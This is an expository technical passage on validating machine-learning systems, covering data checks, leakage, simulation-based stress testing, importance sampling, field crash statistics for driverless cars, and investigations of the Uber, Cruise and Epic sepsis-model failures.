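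The first data test uses a schema, a list of rules that the data should satisfy. Breck and colleagues give the example that an adult is between one and ten feet tall. Distribution checks compare statistics for whole columns, such as the average or the share of missing values, with those of an earlier release. Breck and colleagues also recommend measuring accuracy separately for important groups, since overall accuracy can rise by 1% while accuracy for one country falls by 50%.

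A change of unit shows how these checks differ. Suppose a hospital's risk model has used height in feet, but the research database switches to metres before the next retraining. The training and test data both come from that database, so both are in metres. The preparation script subtracts the average height and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the unit, so the new model scores exactly as well as the old one. A robustness certificate computed on the test set would not change either.

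The software on the wards still sends heights in feet, but the inputs are standardized with an average of 1.70 m and a standard deviation of 0.10 m. For a patient who is 1.75 m (5.74 ft) tall, the model should receive 0.5. Instead it receives (5.74 − 1.70)/0.10, or about 40, which is far outside the range of its training data.

The schema rule misses this fault because 1.75 lies between one and ten, though it would have caught heights in centimetres. A distribution check catches the heights in metres because the average has dropped from about 5.6 to 1.7. If only 5% of the records had changed, the average would have fallen by just 0.2, which a loose threshold might accept. A rule that few adults are under four feet tall would still detect the fault.

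A direct check for consistency between training and serving would also have worked. The team saves the inputs that the running system gives the model, recomputes them for the same patients with the training code, and compares the two. *What's your ML Test Score?* (Bajaj, 2017), a summary of the guide, includes the requirement that features be the same in training and serving. The same check would reveal the sharpening step that an engineer adds to a car's camera but not to its training pictures.

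### Leakage and errors in preparation code

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the training process and makes the test score too high. Suppose a dataset contains ten pictures from each patient, and the script randomly assigns 80% of all pictures to training. The chance that a test picture has none of the same patient's other nine pictures in the training set is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million. The model can then score well by recognizing patients instead of the disease. A simple test is to check that no patient number appears in both the training and test sets. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), on leukemia detection, uses splits that meet this condition.

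Preparation steps can also leak information from the test set into training. A script that computes the average height of all patients before splitting them into training and test sets has already used the test data. The correct order is to split first, compute such statistics from the training data alone, and then apply them to both sets. *Julearn* (2023) describes a library that enforces leakage-free evaluation and lets users run the preparation up to any step and inspect the result.

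Breck and colleagues warn that errors in the code that computes features can be almost impossible to detect once they affect both training and test data, so they recommend testing this code separately. *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* (Grafberger, 2024) describes mlinspect, a tool that inspects such code automatically. It turns ordinary Python code into a graph of operations such as filtering, joining tables and filling in missing values. It then follows individual records through the graph and reports how each operation changes the proportions of chosen groups in the data.

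The tool could expose the script that drops every night-time picture, a fault that the model's test score cannot reveal. If a fifth of the raw pictures were taken at night, the tool's report would show that share falling to zero at the filter that reads timestamps. But the tool has to recognize the operations in the code, so it works best when the code uses common data libraries in a standard way.

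A successor, mlwhatif, creates variants of the pipeline by injecting errors or changing a cleaning step, and then runs them. It saves time by computing shared steps only once. *Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines* (2020) describes a tool that traced one model's low scores to a particular version of a machine-learning library by comparing past runs.

### Errors that nobody thought to test

All these methods require someone to name the possible errors. SAVAGE needs a type of error, a schema needs rules, and mlinspect needs a list of groups to follow. If nobody sets it to compare day with night, the missing pictures go unnoticed. Grafberger points out that data scientists typically don't know in advance which problems to look for, and often discover serious ones only after release. The proposed remedy is a system that tries out hidden variants of the pipeline while the programmer is still writing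 it and suggests corrections, but in 2024 this was still a plan.

Passing one stress test is also weak evidence of passing another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The versions' scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly related, except where two tests targeted the same weakness. A version that coped well with spelling mistakes could still be one of the worst at negation. A team therefore can't substitute a few convenient tests for the rest, and has to base each test on the conditions in which its own system will work.

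## Simulation and the search for rare failures

A simulator lets a team put a complete system into dangerous or unusual conditions and repeat them thousands of times. The trained system usually stays the same while the simulated world around it changes, so the test can measure what the whole system does, such as whether a car stops. The stress tests of data preparation instead changed the training data and retrained the model.

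### What a simulator contains

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, built a simulator to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Each run begins with the positions and speeds of two aircraft, drawn from a statistical model of American radar data. A sensor model calculates each aircraft's measurements, such as the distance and direction of the other. The actual ACAS X program, which the US Federal Aviation Administration supplied as a compiled file, uses these measurements to issue advice. A pilot model starts to follow the first advice after five seconds, and equations of motion move both aircraft forward one second at a time.

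A car simulator has the same parts, plus a program that draws what the camera would see. In both cases some things, which researchers call disturbances, vary at random, such as the wind or the manoeuvres of other people. In this section, x is the full list of disturbances in one run, and p(x) is how likely that list is. For a given x, the simulator produces exactly one history of events.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks:

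- falsification: find any x that makes the system violate its requirement
- most-likely failure analysis: among all such x, find the one with the highest p(x)
- failure probability estimation: compute the chance that an x drawn at random from p leads to a violation

Finding a failure gives engineers something to repair, and its likelihood helps them decide how urgent the repair is. The overall probability of failure matters for official approval. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats falsification and probability estimation as sampling methods, separate from formal methods such as the reachability proofs described earlier. Sampling only requires running the system, so the size of its networks hardly matters, but like any testing it can't prove that no failure exists.

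### A requirement as a number

A bare pass or fail gives a search little guidance, because a run that avoids a collision by a metre counts the same as one that avoids it by a kilometre. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, gives each run a numerical margin instead. The margin is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. (The literature calls this number "robustness", in a narrower sense than the one used here.)

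Corso and colleagues use the example that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. With h for the horizontal and v for the vertical separation, the margin at time t is

max(h(t) − 500, v(t) − 100).

The margin at each moment is the larger of the two values because the aircraft are safe if either separation is big enough. Since the aircraft must never be too close, the margin for the whole run is the smallest margin at any moment. If the aircraft come closest at 300 feet horizontally and 160 feet vertically, the run's margin is max(300 − 500, 160 − 100) = max(−200, 60) = 60 feet. For a requirement that something must eventually happen, the run's margin is the largest value over time.

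The margin can also mislead a search. When the horizontal separation is 2,000 feet and the vertical separation is 50 feet, the margin is 1,500, even though the vertical separation is already too small. Corso and colleagues note that quantities with large numerical values can dominate the margin, and that rescaling them requires knowing their ranges in advance.

### Searching for a failure

Falsification becomes a search for the scenario with the lowest margin, and it can stop once it finds a negative one. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the scenarios with low margins, combines parts of them and adds random changes. Bayesian optimization suits slow simulators. After each run, it updates a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts the margin of untried scenarios, and uses it to choose the next run. The usual surrogates work poorly with many variables or many runs. *Bayesian Safety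 Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents one surrogate-based method for all three tasks.

Other algorithms build a scenario step by step, growing a tree of partial runs towards unexplored situations. One variant works backwards from a failure. It was better at finding rare failures of an adaptive cruise control system, but it took more computing time.

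The number of failures a search returns is a poor measure of how many problems the system has. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes 52 scenarios, only four of which were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that did not affect the car's decisions.

### Adaptive stress testing

A search for any failure may find one that no system could avoid, such as an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely path to a failure. It uses reinforcement learning to train an artificial opponent that chooses the disturbances. At each step, the opponent's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. At the end, it receives a bonus if the system failed. Otherwise it receives a penalty, which in tests of aircraft collision avoidance equals the closest distance between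 the aircraft.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so with a large enough bonus the most likely failure gets the best score. Before the bonus, a failure that needs one event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 scores −9.2, while one that needs three independent events, each with a probability of 1 in 100, scores −13.8, so the simpler failure ranks higher in the search.

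The ACAS X program has an internal memory that the opponent cannot read or reset. Lee and colleagues therefore let the opponent choose only the random seed for each step. Replaying the same seeds from the beginning returns the simulation to an earlier situation. The search builds a tree of seed sequences and uses most of its runs to explore promising branches, but it still tries branches it has rarely explored.

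The method ran 2,000 search iterations on each of 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near mid-air collisions in 18. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. The search also found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In some of those 25, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three were told to fly at the same climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this rare flaw and were working on it.

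The 18% is not a failure rate, because the starting positions were ones likely to lead to a near collision and the opponent then steered the pilots towards it. Several of the failures required a pilot to fly against the advice before following it, or to accelerate suddenly towards the other aircraft. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, likewise warn that speeding up the sampling of failures can make the probabilities misleading.

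Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the opponent when only one of them failed. From 27,000 paths in each direction, they found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. Large random simulations also favour ACAS X, but the two counts don't measure how much safer it is. The near collisions are mainly useful for showing engineers where a new version is worse than the old one.

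*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found more probable failures and did so more efficiently. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use on a commercial system, which drives trucks. Adaptive stress testing found failures where random testing found none, as did a method based on a diffusion model, a network that generates examples by gradually removing noise.

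A failing run consists largely of random sensor errors, which don't explain what went wrong. The trucking study therefore used principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation among the failures. The patterns formed recognizable groups, which the researchers traced to specific flaws in the perception system and could reproduce in other driving scenarios. This partly avoids the duplicate problem, because engineers can work on a few causes instead of a long list of crashes.

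### Importance sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability P is to run n random scenarios and divide the number of failures by n. For small P, the standard error of this estimate, as a share of P, is about 1/√(nP). If P is one in a million, three million runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Reducing the standard error to 10% of P takes 100 million runs, which at one second each is more than three years of computing.

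Importance sampling draws the scenarios from another distribution, q, in which failures are common. It then corrects for the change by weighting each failure:

P ≈ (1/n) · Σ fail(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where fail(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. If q makes a scenario 1,000 times as likely as it really is, each failure in that scenario counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose a car leaves its lane when a side wind from the left is more than 4.753 standard deviations above average. If the wind follows a bell curve, this has a probability of one in a million. Now let the simulator draw winds from a bell curve of the same width centred on 4.753. Half of the runs fail, and each failure has the weight

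p(x)/q(x) = exp(11.30 − 4.753x),

which is about 1/80,000 for a wind just strong enough to cause a failure, and smaller for stronger winds. The table shows how many runs an estimate with a 10% standard error takes.

| Winds drawn from a bell curve centred on | Share of runs that fail | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the real distribution) | 1 in a million | 100 million |
| 4.753 | 50% | about 540 |
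| 8 | 99.9% | about 93,000 |

The last row shows that producing more failures can make the estimate worse. About nine-tenths of the true probability comes from winds between 4.75 and 5.2. With the curve centred on 8, only about one run in 500 falls in that range, and that run has far more weight than the others. A team that stopped after 540 runs would often greatly underestimate the probability. A tutorial by Sandia Labs calls this weight degeneracy.

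A worse error occurs when q misses a whole type of failure. Suppose the car also leaves its lane when the wind from the right exceeds 4 standard deviations, perhaps because the network sees that edge of the road less well. This adds about 32 in a million to the failure probability, bringing the true total to 33 in a million. With winds centred on 4.753 from the left, a given run has about a one in 10¹⁸ chance of including such a wind from the right. The 540 runs therefore give an estimate close to one in a million, which is 33 times too low, yet their apparent error is still about 10%. The formula is correct only in the limit of infinitely many runs.

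*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) makes the more general point that the method can fail when q doesn't cover the real distribution effectively. The standard error can't reveal this because it is calculated from the same runs. A modest number of ordinary random runs provides some protection. In the example, 100,000 of them would have a 96% chance of producing at least one failure, compared with about 10% if the probability of failure were one in a million.

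### Finding a good distribution

The second task helps with the third because the most likely failure is a natural place to centre q. *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling* notes that knowing this failure approximately may be enough, because random sampling also picks up nearby failures. If there are several separate types of failure, q needs to cover each of them.

The cross-entropy method finds q iteratively. It runs a batch of scenarios, keeps those with the lowest margins (typically 1% to 20% of the batch), fits a new distribution to them with the appropriate weights, and repeats until the selected runs are actual failures. Multilevel splitting, also known as subset simulation, breaks a rare failure into a series of more common events. If one run in ten has a margin below 50 m, one in ten of those goes below 40 m, and so on through six levels down to zero,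 the failure probability is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. At each level, the program keeps the runs that reached it, copies them, and makes small random changes to the copies.

These methods work less well when a scenario has many random parts, because the weights for all the parts multiply. If q shifts each of 100 independent disturbances by half a standard deviation, the weight of a run typically varies by a factor of about 150 in either direction, so a few runs can again dominate the result. Industry practitioners involved in the review *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already used similar techniques and named scenario spaces with many dimensions as a key limitation.

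### Testing the network and the brakes separately

A colour camera picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels adds 1.8 million dimensions to the search space, each with 256 possible values. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) avoids searching the whole space by splitting the problem in two.

One method simulates the car over a range of speeds and distances, first with an imaginary image network that is always right and then with one that is always wrong. Where the car crashes even with the perfect network, the fault lies elsewhere, and where it stays safe even with the useless one, the network's mistakes don't matter. The remaining cases, where the outcome depends on the network, are called the region of uncertainty. A second program looks for pictures from this region that the real network misclassifies, and a final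 simulation of the complete system checks whether those mistakes cause a crash.

In one example, a car travelling at up to 40 mph approaches a stationary car up to 60 m ahead. Radar detects obstacles within 30 m. Beyond that, the emergency braking system relies on an image network, so only the network's mistakes at more than 30 m can matter. The researchers placed a car on a picture of a desert road and varied its sideways position, distance and brightness. This reduced the search from 1.8 million pixel values to three numbers, and they tried 1,000 combinations. AlexNet, an early image classifier, tended to overlook cars in the middle of the road.

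The table shows what happened when the network missed the car in the complete simulation. The margin is the smallest distance to the obstacle. A negative value means the simulated car went through the obstacle and continued.

| Speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 |

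At 25 mph, the same kind of mistake led to a collision from 40 m but not from 45 m. The researchers also moved the obstacle sideways in two of the failing pictures so that AlexNet recognized it. With speed and distance unchanged, the margin rose from −23.86 to 9.09 m in one case and from −24.38 to 12.41 m in the other, which is good evidence that the network's mistake caused the collisions. Another classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 m away, but this made no difference because the radar covers that distance.

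In a second simulator, a small network detected cows on the road. It classified 95% of its validation pictures correctly, but most of the misclassified pictures the search found led to a collision.

This method connects the model to the system more directly than an accuracy score does. It finds the same kind of critical distance as the stop-sign simulation, but before anyone has to test the network. Its weak point is the assumption that no network is worse than one that is always wrong. In a system with a tracker or other memory, a mixture of right and wrong answers might do more harm. Dreossi and colleagues had to define by hand how a position in the simulation corresponds to a position in the picture. The method also shows that a failure exists without estimating how often it would occur.

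### Weather tests that measure only the model

Two recent studies use artificial weather to find the point where detection fails. The detector does not control a car in either study, so both give model-level results.

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, added fog, rain, snow and four lighting effects to 100 pictures, raising the intensity of each from zero to the maximum in steps of 2.5%. They recorded the lowest intensity at which each detector's answer changed. The average across all pictures and conditions was 71.9% for Faster R-CNN, 43.5% and 43.0% for two versions of YOLO, and 39.6% for Detectron2. The newer YOLO did slightly better in fog (61.1% against 59%) but worse in snow (15.1% against 19.3%).

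They suggest using the average fog level at which a detector first fails as a safety limit, so that a car shouldn't rely on Faster R-CNN when fog exceeds 70%. This limit is too generous, because the detector fails on many pictures at much lower levels. If first failures follow a bell curve with an average of 70% and a standard deviation of 25 points, similar to the spread they report for Detectron2 in fog, the detector already fails on about one picture in six below 45%. The test also compares the detector's output on each altered picture with its output on the original, so a mistake that never changes counts as robust.

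The percentages are settings in an image-editing program, not measurements of weather. In artificial snow, every detector's confidence dropped sharply at the first step, then recovered as the snow got heavier. In rain, it fell abruptly at about 40% and 60%. Pettersen and Zhu attribute these abrupt changes to the software because all the detectors were affected at once. Using such a limit on the road would first require matching the settings to metres of visibility or millimetres of rain.

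They also tested a university racing team's detectors, which recognize cones beside a track. Retraining with artificial bad weather raised the average first failure from 83.9% to 89.6%, but further retraining brought no gain. In snow, every retrained version did worse than the original.

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, come closer to the car's needs by relating detection to stopping distance. In the CARLA simulator, a car drives towards a stop sign at a constant 30 mph (48 km/h) and never brakes. Five detectors examine each picture, and their average confidence has to reach 0.75 before the car gets within stopping distance. For a speed s in km/h, a reaction time r in seconds and a friction coefficient f, the stopping distance in metres is

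s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f).

With a reaction time of one second, this gives about 26 m on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 m on wet asphalt (f = 0.25).

The team ran 972 combinations of weather and obstructions, followed by 1,056 more severe ones. Fog and low sun were the most harmful weather conditions. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign in clear weather, average confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance and reached 0.75 only within about 13.5 m. That is too late to stop, because by the same formula the car travels about 13 m during the reaction time and another 12 m while braking. With the same ambulance on a rainy night, confidence rose to 0.68 at about 16.5 m, fell to 0.55 three metres later, and then rose again.

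The simulated tests used the dry stopping distance of 25.55 m even in heavy rain, where it made the criterion too lenient by a factor of about two. The criterion may also be too strict in another respect, because no car in the test acted on the average of five detectors, and a tracker that had already confirmed the sign could keep tracking it through a brief drop in confidence. The study identifies conditions in which the complete system should be tested, but it can't predict how often a car would run the sign.

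### How far to trust the simulator

Importance sampling reduces the error from having too few runs, but it can't correct an error in the simulator. In the side-wind example, 540 runs are enough to estimate a one-in-a-million failure to within about 10%. But if real winds vary 10% more than the simulator assumes, the true probability is 7.8 in a million. Rare failures depend on the extreme end of a distribution, where a team usually has the fewest measurements.

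The choice of scenarios can matter even more. In simulations that Lee and colleagues cite, ACAS X had a near-collision probability of 1.7 in 10,000 on one set of encounters and 187 in 10,000 on another, more than 100 times as high. Both figures can be correct because the encounters differ. A simulated failure rate therefore means little without a description of the scenarios and evidence that they resemble the intended use. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticizes studies that report failure rates without such evidence.

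A simulator may also leave out something that changes how people behave. Lee and colleagues found failures in which a simulated pilot suddenly flew towards another aircraft. They concluded that these failures were even rarer in reality than in the simulator, because real pilots would already have received a traffic alert, which the simulator did not model. However, the simulator also left out sensor noise, and this omission could hide failures.

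For a car, the camera picture is the hardest part to imitate. The snow tests in two driving simulators, described earlier, suggest how much this can matter. Learned world models can look more realistic, but a realistic picture can still lack the detail that makes a detector fail. A more relevant check than visual similarity is to recreate recorded scenes, run the same network on the real and the generated pictures, and compare how often it misses an object at each distance and how long the misses last. This check covers only the kinds of scene in the recordings.

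A team also needs to test the complete system by running the same scenario in simulation and on a track. It should match the starting positions, speeds and movements of other road users, and compare the detections, the braking and the final outcome. If only the outcomes agree, two errors may have cancelled out. Vassilev and colleagues made a limited set of drives with a real vehicle and found that perception deteriorated broadly as they expected from the simulator. The drives support the direction of their results, but they do not validate particular distances or a failure rate, and they did not test automatic braking.

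The choice of scenarios to repeat on the track also matters, because repeating only the predicted failures cannot reveal failures that the simulator missed. Suppose a simulator predicts that one scenario in 1,000 will fail. A team repeats 20 of the predicted failures and 20 randomly chosen passes. On the track, 12 of the predicted failures really fail, and so does one of the passes. The simulator was right in 31 of 40 cases, but passes make up 99.9% of all scenarios, so if 5% of them really fail, the true failure rate is about 5%, or 50 times the prediction.

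Even if all 20 passes had succeeded on the track, the zero-failure bound would still allow up to 14% of the simulator's passes to be wrong. Individual failures can be confirmed with a few track runs, but confirming a very low failure rate takes many more. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million simulated passes would fail in reality, the team would need about three million clean runs on the track.

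## Records from systems in use

Records from real use include conditions that a simulator's builders left out, such as the actual mix of weather and streets, pedestrians who cross in unexpected places, and the staff who supervise the cars. They show how the complete system performs without anyone having to model the camera or the brakes. But serious failures are rare, so it takes a long time to collect enough data to draw conclusions about them, and by then the maker may have replaced the software that was in use.

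### How many miles a record needs

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. In 2013, American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, a record without a single death would need to cover

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

at 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015.

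One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths to about 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Checking the rate of more common events takes far less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system matches that rate.

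Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. But Waymo considers this mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, so it doesn't report them separately.

The national death rate is also a poor baseline for city streets. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in four urban areas, excluding motorways, or 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles. Against this baseline, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough, half the original requirement.

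### Crash rates of driverless cars

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to be compared with human drivers on less severe crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed study from Waymo's own research programme. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives the study's main result as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. The table adds two comparisons from 2026. All rates are per million miles.

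| Source | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Suspected serious injury | – | – | −85% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
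| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The 68% reduction has a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The 95% reduction is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the human baseline is right, the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%.

Finding a fair human baseline is harder than doing the statistics. US rules require operators of driverless cars to report crashes, and until June 2025 this included even the slightest contact. Human drivers don't report most minor crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 incidents from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. For the 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars, they answered "yes" for 25 and "maybe" for 39,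 and they counted both groups.

The result depends heavily on that judgement. Waymo's crash rate would be 88% below the human rate if only the 25 clear cases were counted, and about 80% above it if all 372 incidents were. The second comparison is unfair because it counts every scrape by a Waymo car but only the reported crashes of human drivers. Still, the difference between the two figures shows why a crash count is nearly useless without a stated threshold.

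The human baseline also depends on which streets it covers. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a baseline of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adjusts its figure for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues cover the wider urban area, including Oakland, and don't adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo's injury rate of 0.67 is 90% below the first baseline but only 47% below the second. The 47% isn't a proper estimate because it mixes two definitions of an injury crash, but Waymo's rate is lower even in this unfavourable comparison.

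Many robotaxis drive empty, which probably explains part of the reduction in injuries, since there are fewer people to injure. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the counted crashes had nobody inside. But this doesn't explain the 82% reduction that Waymo reports in crashes where an airbag opened, because airbags open in empty cars too.

Another objection is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. An insurance study that Waymo cites partly addresses this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Waymo has also compared its cars with how well a sober driver watching the hazard would avoid collisions, but there is no crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

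The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than average human drivers in the same cities is strong. It does not cover other companies, motorways or snow. Some kinds of crash are still too rare to judge. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists, 1.19 times the human rate, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69.

### Tempe, 2018: a tracker that lost its memory

Investigations of single crashes can explain why a system fails, which crash rates don't. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software had computed.

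The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The perception software then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above |
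| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the program that predicted her path discarded her earlier positions. A single position gives no direction of movement, so the program predicted that she would either stay still or follow the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It never predicted that she would keep walking across the road. At 3.9 seconds, the car was 74 m away and, at the system's braking limit of 7 m/s², needed about 29 m to stop once the brakes were fully on.

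Two later stages made the outcome worse. When the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms. After that second, it was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not to reduce the impact. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been streaming a television show and looked up about one second before the impact.

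A robustness certificate for the perception network would not have revealed the fault, which was in how another program responded when the label changed between inputs. An ordinary accuracy test might have shown that the network often mislabelled people pushing bicycles, but only if the test set contained such people. Even then, the score would not have shown that switching between wrong labels could be more dangerous than keeping the same wrong label.

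Engineers could have found the problem by testing the path predictor alone, without any pictures. They could have given it the positions of someone walking steadily across the road, changed the label every few steps, and checked whether the predicted path still crossed the road. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the label changes.

Test driving had not revealed the fault either, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Even if none of those trips had such a failure, the zero-failure bound would still allow a rate of one failure in about 17,000 trips. Few of the trips would have involved a pedestrian crossing at that spot at night.

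### San Francisco, 2023: a car that moved again

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 m. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent.

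Before the crash, the outputs of the car's models were largely correct. The car tracked the pedestrian as she crossed its lane and correctly predicted that she would clear it in time. About five seconds before the car hit her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the software did not account for collisions between other road users, so it did not prepare for one.

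After the Nissan hit her, the car lost track of her and then recognized her only intermittently. Exponent found that the car would have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. The car was not braking hard until after it hit her.

The second failure began when the collision detector classified the impact as a hit from the side. By then the pedestrian was so close to the bumper that the car's body largely hid her from the laser sensors, though a side camera showed her legs the whole time. The software was designed to pull over after a side impact, which is called reaching a "minimal risk condition". The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then moved off again. It reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h) before the resistance of her body made a wheel spin, which caused the software to stop the car.

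Tests of pedestrian detection on ordinary street scenes would not have exposed this. A test of the collision detector could have, if it had included people hidden under the front of the car, but few developers have such recordings. A more practical test would assume the detector is wrong. Engineers could simulate a person under the stopped car, feed the next stage the label "side impact", and check whether the car drives off. Replacing one stage's output in this way would also have worked for Tempe.

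The test also suggests a remedy that doesn't require a better detector. After any impact with a person who may still be nearby, the car should stay where it is and wait for a remote operator, because moving can kill someone and waiting blocks traffic for only a few seconds. Koopman likewise argues that the car should not have moved without a remote operator's approval.

### Who writes the record

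The San Francisco crash also shows how much a field record depends on the company that supplies it. In the report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, Quinn Emanuel's lawyers found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Cruise played or tried to play the full video in its briefings with regulators but did not mention the dragging. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

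Even the investigation has gaps. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those at General Motors. Safety engineering was outside the scope of both commissioned reports.

The cause of a crash is often disputed. Quinn Emanuel stressed that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan's driver, which is true but doesn't explain why the Cruise car moved again. In Tempe, the NTSB faulted the software, the pedestrian, the distracted operator, Uber's safety culture and Arizona's lack of oversight. A database that assigns each crash one cause would omit most of these investigations' findings.

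Crash statistics have a related weakness, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that were serious enough to report, but without the mileage nobody can tell whether that is high for the distance driven. A company with a poor record has less reason to publish its mileage, so the published rates may make the industry as a whole look safer than it is.

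### A sepsis model in independent hands

Hospitals face the same problem when a supplier evaluates its own model. Hundreds of American hospitals have used a model from Epic, a maker of medical-records software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Prompt treatment improves the chance of survival. Epic reported that the model ranked patients by risk with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

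*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those stays involved sepsis.

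The benefit to patients was smaller still, because doctors already treat many cases of sepsis promptly without an alert. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. An AUC does not measure this benefit, because its calculation leaves out what the doctors already know.

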